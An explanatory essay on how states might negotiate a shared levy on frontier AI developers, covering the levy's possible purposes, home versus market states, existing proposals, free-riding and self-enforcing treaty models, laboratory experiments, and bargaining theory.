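# International Bargaining over a Shared Levy on Frontier AI

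## What a shared levy on frontier AI would be, and what has been proposed

A shared levy on frontier AI is a charge that several states would agree to impose, on common terms, on companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under a minimal agreement, each state would collect the charge, keep the money and promise only not to undercut the others. Alternatively, the states could pay some or all of the proceeds into a common fund for AI safety research, inspecting AI companies or giving poorer countries access to the technology. "Levy" is a broad term for taxes, fees and compulsory contributions. The levy base, or what the charge applies to, could be chips, computing time, revenue, profit or other quantities.

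No shared levy on frontier AI exists, and as of December 2026 no group of states is negotiating one. Most work on taxing AI concerns a single country, usually the United States. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American local, state or federal governments, from taxes on data centre electricity to public ownership of AI companies. Far fewer people have written about an international levy. It raises the question of why one government should get to charge companies based in another country, which a purely national tax can mostly avoid.

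### What the levy would be for

How a levy should be designed depends on its purpose. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes three purposes: redistributing AI's gains, discouraging harm by putting a price on it, and funding the industry's regulators. The paper is about the United States, but the distinction also applies to a group of countries. It probably matters more there, because governments that all say they want to "tax AI" may want quite different things.

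One purpose of a levy is to raise revenue. Governments rely largely on taxes on work. The US government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporations, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates cited in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI systems replace a good share of employees, payroll tax revenue will shrink while company profits grow, so a revenue levy should fall on companies' profit, their revenue, or their returns above some threshold. The rate need not correspond to any damage AI causes, but it has to raise enough money without discouraging so much investment and use that there is little left to tax. Replacing even 1 per cent of US payroll tax would take $18 billion a year.

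A levy can instead put a price on harm that a company causes other people and does not pay for. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax. Ideally, the charge per unit of the activity equals the damage that one more unit does. The company then does less of it, switches to a less harmful method, or raises its prices so that customers buy less. It responds this way only if it can still reduce what the government taxes, so electricity or computing time makes a better base than last year's profit.

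Much of the harm that Faivre and Cen examine in detail is local, though. An Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The state's utilities commission, which needed no treaty to act, makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years. The case for pricing harm jointly rests on harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks that use frontier models, AI-assisted bioweapons, or loss of control over an AI system. But Faivre and Cen class the probability and size of catastrophic harm as inherently speculative, and the correct rate can't be calculated without an estimate of the damage. They allow that a uniform rate on some measurable proxy can serve as a second-best, and where a harm is hard to reverse they would place the charge early, nearer to a model's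 development than its use. States would therefore have to negotiate the rate, and experts could tell them little more than that it should be above zero.

Paying for oversight requires much less money. The fee falls on whatever creates the need for supervision, such as training runs above a certain amount of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems), and it must raise enough to cover the regulator's budget. American tobacco companies already pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. An international inspectorate would surely cost more, perhaps many times more, but still very little compared with one per cent of payroll tax.

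These purposes also conflict. A levy that reduces a harm by pricing it shrinks its own base, so a fund that depends on it loses income as the policy starts to work, whereas an inspectorate needs steady funding. A levy high enough to replace lost income tax gives companies and their governments a strong reason to oppose it. States could probably agree soonest on a supervisory fee, though it would do the least for a finance minister worried about payroll tax receipts. Whatever the levy's purpose, Faivre and Cen point out that tax revenue can go to unrelated spending unless a statute earmarks it. The equivalent in an agreement between states would be a clause binding each treasury, which would be a demanding commitment.

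### Home states and market states

People and firms in almost every country use frontier AI, but very few countries have companies that build it. Home states are those where these companies have their headquarters, and market states are those whose people and firms pay for systems built elsewhere.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, name eight developers. The six leading companies are all American-owned (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) or Chinese-owned (DeepSeek and Alibaba). They judge the other two, Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, to be in a second rank. Ownership matters more here than location. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent is American, and Britain is for most purposes a market state.

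Chips and data centres follow the same pattern. Irwin and colleagues, drawing on work by Vili Lehdonvirta and others, describe a "Compute North" of a few rich countries that hold the advanced chips, get first access to them and can regulate them. Users in their "Compute South" have to rent time on those machines. A country in the Compute South cannot charge much of a levy on hardware in another country.

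This geography limits what a coalition, meaning the group of states that join and apply an agreement, could reach. If the United States and China both stayed out and the other states charged developers based in their own territory, they would collect from Mistral, perhaps from G42, and from hardly any other important developer. They would also handicap the few firms that might one day compete with the leaders. Charging where the customers are avoids this. Irwin and colleagues argue for a surcharge on tokens (the units of text or other data that an AI model reads or writes), partly because countries in the Compute South would then get revenue too. They also take seriously the objection that the AI superpowers could veto it.

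Taxing profit in the country where the customers are is harder, because of a rule that dates to the 1920s. According to Human Rights Watch, thousands of bilateral tax treaties generally let a government tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a "permanent establishment", a physical presence, in the country. A company that sells over the internet may not need one. Facebook, for example, has about 65 million users in Bangladesh and no office there. An AI company can likewise sell subscriptions to a country's people and firms while its staff, servers and software rights are elsewhere. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis of six American technology giants that earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024. Only 30% of the taxes they reported went to foreign governments, and tax havens got a disproportionate share of that.

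Market states also face problems that don't come from the rule. Kenya, for example, has no tax treaty with the United States that could contain the rule. In 2021 it introduced a 1.5% tax on the digital services of foreign providers, and in December 2024 it replaced that with an effective 3% levy on their gross digital revenue. Together the taxes brought in $12 million in the latest fiscal year for which Human Rights Watch gives a figure. The organisation attributes the low revenue to the difficulty of enforcing a tax on overseas companies without help from other governments, and adds that American pressure has pushed other countries to withdraw similar taxes. If that is right, a new right to tax AI profits would do little for a country like Kenya unless other governments helped it collect the tax.

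Home states have less power to tax AI companies than the companies' locations suggest. Much of a technology company's value lies in software and other intangible assets, which it can assign to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. An opinion article in DT Next notes that Apple used Irish subsidiaries to pay as little as 0.005% on its European profits, until the European Union ordered it to pay €13 billion in back taxes, and argues that nothing would stop OpenAI or Anthropic from doing much the same. Even the United States therefore has something to gain from common rules.

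But American politicians have also begun to claim AI's gains for Americans. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax, based on company stock, that would seed a public wealth fund. IFOW's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), a British commentary, describes American ideas ranging from a one-off 50% tax to public shareholdings, and argues that Britain's situation is different and more hazardous. A government that held a large block of AI shares would have a new reason to oppose a foreign levy, since the levy would reduce the value of those shares.

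### What people have proposed

In the forums where they might take up a levy, states are mostly discussing other matters. The main talks on taxing digital business run through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In June 2026 Rebecca Burch, the top US delegate there, said that AI did not belong in the talks because the problem would be too hard to define and the talks would never move forward (Bloomberg Tax, *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund has not proposed an AI tax either. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, wrote in October that governments should design tax systems that "do not excessively favor or impede automation" (The Rio Times, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*, 2026).

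Diplomacy over frontier AI itself concerns safety rather than revenue. In September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) describes the meeting and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 political leaders called that same week for mandatory safety testing and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed. Such an institution would need a budget, and a fee on developers would be an obvious source.

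The proposals come mostly from outside governments. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, is a partial exception. He said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI as a bloc, but that he was unsure how.

The clearest call for an international levy comes from the Oxford professor Ben Ansell in *Taxing times*, a paper mainly about Britain's own taxes. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published it in August 2026. If AI concentrates wealth and perhaps causes mass unemployment, Ansell suggests a token tax to capture part of the value that AI models create. He thinks the tax would probably need international cooperation. The National quotes him arguing that Britain could not act alone because British firms that use AI would pay a tax that their foreign rivals escape, and because Britain would have to ask companies based mostly in the United States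 and China to submit to continuous auditing for the sake of British revenue. IPPR, which The National describes as close to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's leadership team, presents the tax as something to explore in its press release for the paper, *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026).

The auditing problem seems as serious for countries that would follow Britain as for Britain itself, and it is harder to solve through the tax's design than Ansell's other objection, the harm to competitiveness. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, so a London law firm would pay nothing extra, though the treasury would give up what may be a large part of the revenue. Auditing requires checking the token count with the developer or the company that runs its servers, and a coalition made up only of market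 states would have to request that access from abroad, just as Britain would.

Other writers would rather reform the existing corporate tax than create a tax for AI. If states could agree on how to divide the right to tax multinational profit, the agreement would cover AI profit too. The DT Next writer wants a multilateral framework that taxes AI-driven activity where it occurs. Human Rights Watch looks to the tax convention that UN members are negotiating. Part of the draft would let countries tax technology companies, including cloud computing providers, based on where their users are, as Bloomberg Law's *UN Draft Treaty Would Expand Nations’ Rights to Tax Tech Giants* (2026) reported. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a global profit tax that would build on the OECD's minimum tax and fall most heavily on the most profitable companies. These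 approaches avoid having to define AI. But a profit tax raises nothing from a company without profit, and the DT Next writer concedes that many AI companies have yet to make a taxable one. Such a tax could not be relied on to pay for oversight now, while companies are building the systems that need it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a Global Fund for AI that would help developing countries build AI infrastructure and capacity, as dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reported in September. Contributions would be voluntary, so rich countries could decline to pay, which makes the fund closer to development aid than to a levy. But if states pooled the proceeds of a levy, they would need somewhere to send them, and the fund could serve that purpose.

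## Why states free-ride on a common levy

A state free-rides on a levy when it benefits from what other states' money pays for and pays nothing itself. If states pool the proceeds in a common fund, each government gives up money it could have spent at home, so it would rather the others paid. If each state keeps what it collects, there is no common fund to free-ride on, but a state can still gain by taxing data centres less than its neighbours do and attracting them away. Economists study the first problem as a public-good problem and the second as tax competition, and a shared AI levy could face both.

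### A fund that benefits payers and non-payers alike

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Published research on keeping AI systems under control comes close to being one. So does an inspectorate that stops a dangerous training run, because it lowers the risk for states that never contributed. Computing time for poorer countries is a weaker example, since a fund could refuse it to states that don't pay. But the countries that could contribute most don't need it, so the threat of refusal gives them little reason to pay.

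Suppose 20 identical states each decide whether to pay 1 unit into a fund, and every unit paid gives each state a benefit smaller than 1, say 0.3. A state that pays gets 0.3 back from its own unit, so it loses 0.7 by paying, whatever the others do. If k other states pay, a state gets 0.3k by staying out and 0.3(k + 1) − 1 by paying, which is 0.7 less.

Suppose each unit a state pays into the levy is worth b = 0.3 to each of 20 states, or 6 in all. A state that pays one unit gets back only 0.3, so it saves 0.7 by not paying, whatever the others do. If every state paid, each would gain 20 × 0.3 − 1 = 5, but if every state follows its own interest, nobody pays and each gains nothing. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and it arises whenever b is below 1 but b times the number of states is above 1. Adding states makes the common gain larger but doesn't solve the problem. With 100 states,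 full cooperation would be worth 29 to each, and each would still save 0.7 by not paying. The Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed, with its voluntary contributions, would put governments in roughly this position.

### Agreements that hold without an enforcer

States could sign a treaty, but no world government can make them join or stay. The treaty has to be a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

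Economists first worked out that test for cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) asked why a firm would stay in a cartel that holds back output to raise the price, when firms outside it sell more at the same high price. In their model the outsiders always earn more than the members. They quote George Stigler's remark that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". But a firm that leaves also weakens the cartel, which lowers the price it will get outside. A cartel is internally stable if this loss is enough to keep every member in, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number of identical firms, some cartel always passes both tests. That cartel can be very small. In their example it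 has three firms, however many more the industry has.

Economists who study environmental treaties adopted these tests in the early 1990s. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used two different models, one of which has the same countries interact indefinitely, and found in both that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco reached a similar result in 1993. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then. It reports that in the founding papers, typically two or three countries join without some extra inducement, and that a later paper, using the field's most common cost and benefit functions, found that at most four would join.

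The example of the 20 states and their fund shows why the number is so small. Suppose the states in an agreement decide together whether to pay, counting only the benefits to members. Each unit a member pays returns 0.3 to each of the s members, or 0.3s in all. Three members would get back only 0.9 per unit, so they don't pay, while four would get back 1.2 and do.

| States in the agreement | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | A member that left would gain |
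|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5 | – | 5.7 |

An agreement of four states holds. If one member leaves, the other three stop paying and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.2. A fifth state would not join, because it already gets 1.2 from the four members' payments and would get only 0.5 as a member. If it did join, it would soon leave, since the other four would keep paying without it. In every larger agreement, up to all 20 states, any single member likewise gains 0.7 by leaving, the same amount it saved by not paying in the game without a treaty.

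The treaty achieves only a little. Its four members gain 0.2 each and the other sixteen states gain 1.2 each, for a total of 20, against 100 if everyone paid. In this model, broad agreements form where there is little to gain from them. If b were only 0.06, it would take 17 states to make paying worthwhile, but each member would gain just 0.02, and even full participation would give each state only 0.2. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019) uses a similar game in which a contribution costs 5 and gives every player 2, and the stable agreement has three members whatever the number of players.

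### Requiring everyone to join

Treaties often contain a minimum participation clause, which brings them into force only when enough states have ratified. A clause that required all 20 states would seem to eliminate free-riding. Each state would know that it gets 5 if it signs and 0 if it doesn't, because nobody pays without its signature.

Suppose 19 states have signed and one refuses. The clause requires the 19 to abandon the levy, but if they went ahead anyway, each would gain 4.7 and the holdout would get 5.7 without paying. Abandoning the levy would earn them nothing except a reputation for keeping their word. A holdout that expects them to take the gain will wait, so the clause helps only if the holdout believes they would abandon the levy. Writing automatic lapse into the treaty doesn't settle this, because the same 19 governments can sign a new treaty the week after.

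Members can credibly threaten to stop paying if only three remain, because three states that went on paying would lose 0.1 each. But this threat works like a clause requiring four states, and four would have joined anyway.

Theorists who are more hopeful about treaties mostly make a different assumption about what happens after a state leaves. As Grabisch and colleagues explain, the small coalitions come from assuming that the remaining members adjust and carry on, while another line of work gets a treaty of all countries by assuming that any departure destroys it completely. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, extends this second assumption so that a signatory's withdrawal cancels every agreement built on its signature. He proves that a universal agreement, once reached, then lasts for good. But states may never reach one, because a state that would do well in some smaller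 arrangement can refuse to sign, and agreements may form and dissolve without end. Much of what Heitzig proves about reaching a universal agreement also depends on unlimited side payments, money that some states pay others to make joining worthwhile.

I think the pessimistic assumption fits the record better, since the other parties kept the treaty when Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and when the United States left the Paris Agreement. A levy that was paying inspectors' salaries would be just as awkward to shut down in protest. Grabisch and colleagues suggest a milder remedy, an exit charge, which in their example can make a larger agreement stable. But the charge doesn't deter states from staying out, and it might make some of them warier of joining. For this reason, Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce participation as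 well as compliance.

### Undercutting a levy that each state keeps

A government that taxes a company and spends the money on its own citizens avoids the fund's difficulty, because it gives no money to other countries. The danger with such a levy is that the taxed activity moves abroad.

Suppose a state's AI data centres form a tax base of 100, on which it already collects other taxes at 20%. If it introduces a 5% levy on its own and 30% of the base moves abroad, the levy raises 3.5 from the remaining 70. The state also loses the 6 it used to collect in other taxes on the 30 that left, so it ends up 2.5 worse off. If every state had introduced the levy together, the data centres could not have avoided it by moving, and the state would have gained 5.

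These figures are invented, and the 30% matters most. The state breaks even if a fifth of the base leaves, because the 5% levy on the remaining 80 raises 4, and the state loses 20% of the 20 that left, which is also 4. If less leaves, the state gains by acting alone. With a 1% levy, the break-even share drops to just under 5%, though a smaller levy would presumably drive less away.

Even if every state agrees to the levy, each still has a reason to undercut the others. Suppose all 20 states charge the levy and one of them drops it. That state loses 5 in revenue, which it recovers if it attracts data centres worth 25, taxed at its ordinary 20%. The other 19 states have a combined base of 1,900, so it needs to attract only 1.3% of what they host. A tax haven has more to gain as more states apply the levy, whereas a free-rider on a common fund saves 0.7 however many others pay.

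Faivre and Cen consider leakage, the movement of activity to places where a tax doesn't apply, a serious risk for taxes on data centres, and think coordinated adoption would reduce it. They add that a company that stays can also lose ground to foreign competitors with lower costs. Some American states have been competing to attract data centres by offering incentives. Ohio and Utah have recently moved to limit those incentives or attach conditions to them, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Virginia acted without waiting for other states, which suggests that its lawmakers expected most data centres to stay. A finished data centre can't move, but a company can build its next one elsewhere if that place has the power and chips.

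The arithmetic also applies only to a tax base that can move abroad. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a levy on AI value counted in the customers' country raises about 3.7% of output whether the servers are at home or mostly offshore, although this follows largely from how the simulation defines the base.

Tax competition helps an agreement in one way: it makes the threat to abandon the levy credible when a major host of data centres pulls out. That threat is hard to believe when 19 states are benefiting from a fund. But if 30% of a remaining state's base would follow the data centres abroad, that state loses 2.5 by keeping the levy and would rather drop it. A clause that made the levy depend on the few largest hosts would therefore be credible, but it would also let any one of them block the levy.

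### What happens when people play these games

Scott Barrett, whose 1994 paper helped start the theory, and Astrid Dannenberg have tested parts of it in laboratory experiments in which German university students played for real money.

*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) reports an experiment in which 300 students played in groups of five. In the ordinary game, a contribution cost a player 5 and gave every member of the group 2, so the game was a prisoners' dilemma. Before each of four phases, the group voted on whether to play this game or a "tipping" game, in which non-contributors got nothing from other people's contributions, so contributing was the best choice once two or three others did it. In one version, the tipping game paid each player 10 if everyone contributed, the same as full cooperation in the ordinary game, and all 20 groups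 were playing it by the second phase. In another version, it paid only 8. All 20 groups then started with the ordinary game, where contributions fell from 62% in the opening round to 5% in the last, and half of them never left it. The groups that tried the tipping game ended up contributing fully and earned more. Groups that had cooperated somewhat better in the ordinary game were slower to switch and earned less as a result.

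A levy could pay for something only its members get, such as a shared testing service whose certificates all members accept. That would resemble the tipping game, though excluding others would waste some of the benefit. Diplomats may well prefer a universal fund that offers more in theory, as many of the students did.

Barrett and Dannenberg's 2019 experiment tested a minimum participation rule. Groups of five could vote to link the public good to trade, so that contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. Under one rule, a single vote introduced the link. Under the other, the link required four votes out of five, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. Each rule was tested with 20 groups, in a setting where the gains from trade were low. With the single-vote rule, every group tried linkage at the first opportunity, but fewer than half got everyone to contribute,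 and the groups that failed seldom recovered. With the threshold, only 40% of groups tried linkage at first, but 75% were using it by the end, and contributions in those groups were between 97% and 100%. A majority vote that did not commit its supporters to contribute did no better than the single-vote rule, so the commitment seems to have mattered more than the number of votes required.

This is good evidence that an entry-into-force threshold can reassure states that they won't be the only ones paying. It doesn't show that the clause requiring all 20 states would work, because the tariffs in the experiment made joining worthwhile for outsiders once enough others had joined. Without a similar penalty, a state that holds out still does better outside the agreement.

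Fear of a catastrophe might also deter free-riding. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought returned €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. The players first announced nonbinding targets and pledges. When they knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. Those 20 groups proposed an average target of about 166 chips, higher than the groups that knew the threshold, but bought fewer than 80 on average.

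Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point where cooperation breaks down, with 500 more students and the same prices. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold lies in a range 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so the player buys it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so the player doesn't. In theory, players stop buying once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips, and behaviour changed as predicted. With a range from 145 to 155, four groups out of ten avoided the loss for certain and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range from 140 to 160, no group avoided it. The share of players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged fell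 from 98% with a known threshold to 18% with the widest range.

The threshold for a frontier AI catastrophe is surely uncertain. Nobody can say how much spending on oversight would prevent one, or whether any amount would. The experiments suggest that governments in this position will announce ambitious totals and pay much less. An uncertain threshold still seems to help, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing one cooperate more than groups facing none. Negotiators could also set a known target by costing a particular institution, such as an inspectorate with a fixed budget. But falling short would only mean a smaller inspectorate, so governments would lack the fear that made the students in the experiments pay.

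Students with equal endowments and a few euros at stake are a rough stand-in for governments. The equal endowments are probably the bigger problem, because states are very unequal in frontier AI.

### Where the model fits AI badly

A model with twenty identical states is a reasonable approximation of a climate negotiation among mid-sized emitters. Frontier AI companies, however, are almost all American or Chinese, which makes cooperation on a levy easier in some ways and harder in others.

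When only a few states matter, each can see that its own choice decides the outcome. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that if avoiding a catastrophe takes both China and the United States, each has reason to act once it is confident that the other will. They then face a coordination problem, in which free-riding is no longer the best response. Two states can also respond to each other directly. Barrett and Dannenberg explain the relative success of trade agreements this way, since countries trade in pairs and each can punish the other without hurting third countries. A state may even care enough to pay alone. The United States funds its own office for testing AI models without any treaty, and other countries benefit from whatever that office makes public.

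Recent models of agreements on AI itself assume two rival powers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race between two states or blocs and finds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier development and concludes that it can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret breakout takes less and less time, and in one of his examples cooperation can last only until month 18.9.

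A levy should be easier to keep than a pause, because a government would have to repeal it in public, and repeal would lower its companies' costs rather than give them a sudden lead. A government could cheat less visibly by charging the levy and returning the money through subsidies or cheap electricity, which the other side would find harder to prove. But a levy averts a more remote danger than a pause does, so the two powers have less reason to want one.

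The more serious mismatch between the 20-state game and reality is that some governments may not want what the levy would fund. In the game, all the states agree that full participation is worth 5 to each of them, and they disagree only about who should pay. Faivre and Cen describe the objection that taxing AI could slow investment and productivity and weaken a country against its competitors. A home state that accepts this objection sees a cost well above 1 for each unit it raises. If it also regards international oversight as a step towards global governance, as the White House science adviser suggested at the Security Council, then its benefit, b, is zero or negative. Assurances that everyone else will pay can persuade a free-rider, but they won't persuade this government, because it doesn't want the oversight.

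If a state that hosts major developers stayed out, the others could go ahead without it, but their levy would achieve little if it taxed developers where they are based. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that, when countries differ, large stable coalitions form only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. A fair example would be a levy agreed by dozens of states that are mainly markets for AI, with Mistral as the main payer.

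Even a home state that values oversight as much as everyone else would have reason to refuse. If the 20 states, the benefit of 0.3 and the total of 20 units stay the same, but two home states pay 10 units each because the companies are theirs, every state still receives 20 × 0.3 = 6. The 18 others pay nothing and gain 6 each, while the home states lose 4 each even though both comply. The total gain is still 100, as it was when everyone paid. The other states could bring the two home states back to zero with 8 units in side payments, out of the 108 they gain, but neither home state has any reason to settle for zero. A levy on users' spending would spread the payments out again and bring back something like the original game.

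## How bargaining theory divides the burden and the gains

A home state that would lose by joining a levy will want compensation, and it can hold out for more than it would lose. How much more it gets depends mainly on what each side would have without a deal.

### Splitting the gain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described two parties who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way, such as two nations that trade. He assumed that both are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He then set three conditions for a settlement: no other settlement is better for both parties, parties in identical positions get the same, and removing options that they would not have chosen does not change the result. Only one settlement meets all three, and it maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. If the parties can also pay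 each other money, each gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, which is whatever the agreement adds to the two outside options.

Suppose an agreement between one home state and one market state would be worth 100 in total, counting revenue, safer AI and anything else the two governments value. Without it, the home state would have 60 and the market state 10. The agreement adds 30, so each side gets 15 more than its outside option. The home state ends up with 75 and the market state with 25. The product of the gains is 15 × 15 = 225. An 80–20 split would give a product of only 20 × 10 = 200.

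Now suppose the market state can tax AI companies' local sales by itself. Its outside option rises to 25, and the home state's falls to 50 because its companies pay some of that tax. The surplus is now 25, and splitting it equally gives the home state 62.5 and the market state 37.5. The market state gets 12.5 more than it would without the power to tax, even if it gives up its own tax under the agreement.

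The home state might then threaten tariffs on the market state's exports. If the tariffs would change the outside options to 55 and 5, the surplus is 40, each side gets 20 of it, and the split returns to 75 and 25. The home state's share is always 50 plus half the difference between the outside options, and that difference is again 50.

Threatening a tariff can therefore increase the home state's share even if the tariff would hurt the home state, as long as it would hurt the market state more. With outside options of 45 and −5, the split would again be 75 and 25, although imposing the tariff would leave the home state 5 worse off than tolerating the tax. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to such threats, assuming that the parties can bind themselves to carry them out. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*,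 doubt that bargainers can usually do that. A market state might reasonably take the first tariff threat seriously and ignore the second. Governments have threatened tariffs over taxes on digital services.

### Walking out and waiting

In these examples each side receives its outside option for as long as the talks are deadlocked. Binmore and colleagues distinguish these deadlock payoffs, which determine how the surplus is split, from what a party could get by leaving the talks for good. An exit option affects the deal only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. The party then gets the value of its exit option, and the other side takes the rest. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested this theory on people bargaining in a laboratory. It predicted their deals better than the usual method, which treats every outside option as a starting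 point for the split.

For a levy, the distinction matters most if a market state agrees to suspend its own tax during the talks. The home state would then have 60 and the market state 10, as in the first example, so the split is 75 and 25. The market state could still walk out and tax alone, but that would give it only 25, the same as its share of the deal. By suspending the tax, it loses the whole 12.5 it would have gained by keeping the tax in force during the talks.

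Delay also costs the two sides different amounts. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how that affects the split when two parties take turns making offers. Suppose a gain that arrives one round later is worth 95% of its present value to the patient party and 85% to the impatient one. The patient party opens by offering just enough that the other would not rather wait and make its own proposal. If x is the patient party's share when it proposes and y is the impatient party's share when that one proposes, then

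1 − x = 0.85y and 1 − y = 0.95x.

Solving these gives x = 0.15 ÷ 0.1925, or about 78%. The parties agree at once because both can work out what waiting would bring. If the impatient party opens instead, the patient one still gets about 74%, so patience matters much more than going first. In the first example, a 78% share of the surplus of 30 would give the home state about 83 in total and leave the market state about 17.

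Home states have reason to be patient about a levy, because their companies keep earning without it. A market state whose payroll tax receipts are falling has less time, as does any government that thinks the world needs inspectors before the next generation of models arrives. Impatience weakens a bargaining position, so the governments most worried about AI would get the worst terms.

These results concern two parties. Binmore and colleagues report that when three parties take turns proposing, any division can be an equilibrium if the parties are moderately patient. Bargaining theory therefore can't predict a single split for talks among the United States, China, the EU and everyone else. The split would depend more on the rules of the talks, such as who drafts the text and who can block it.

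### Passing the deal at home

Governments also have to get an agreement through at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described this as a game on two levels, one between governments and the other between each government and its own legislature, agencies and interest groups. He called the set of agreements that would pass at home a government's "win-set". Ratification in his sense need not involve a vote. For example, a union can in effect reject an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate with it.

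A small win-set makes it harder to get concessions from a negotiator. In the first example, both states gain from any split that gives the home state between 60 and 90. If the home state's legislature would reject anything below 80, the market state can get at most 20, instead of 25. But if the legislature insists on at least 95, there is no deal, even though both states could have gained from one.

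American negotiators often use this advantage. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and during the Panama Canal talks the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result. Other governments know that the warning is partly a tactic and partly true. In an earlier round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, and Congress refused. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the government breaks its word without having meant to cheat. A country that agreed to a levy because the United States had signed might reasonably wait for Congress to act before charging anyone.

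The politics of a levy would shrink the American win-set further. Putnam expects groups that bear a concentrated cost to have special influence over ratification. Faivre and Cen similarly argue that AI companies are rich and technically expert, while the workers, consumers and taxpayers who would benefit from AI taxes are many and scattered. They expect the companies to push for narrow tax bases, exemptions and credits. A levy could therefore pass at home and still raise much less than the negotiators had agreed.

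Disagreement within a country can also help a foreign negotiator, who may find allies there. American politicians who want to tax AI companies, for example, could support a levy whose proceeds stay in the United States. They would have much less reason to support one that sent the money to a fund in Geneva.

### What each party can threaten or offer

The United States has the best outside option. It can tax its companies without anyone's agreement, and it has already imposed a charge on some chip sales. Under a rule from January 2026, Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese firms if it pays 25% of those sales to the US government, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). As of mid-May, none of the ten approved buyers had received a chip, so the charge had raised nothing. Still, its rate is much higher than that of any likely international levy, and the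 US government would keep all the revenue.

Control over chips also gives the United States something to trade or withhold. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Countries that rely on American chips for their data centres would have to weigh a levy on American companies against the risk to their supply. Withholding chips would also cost American companies sales.

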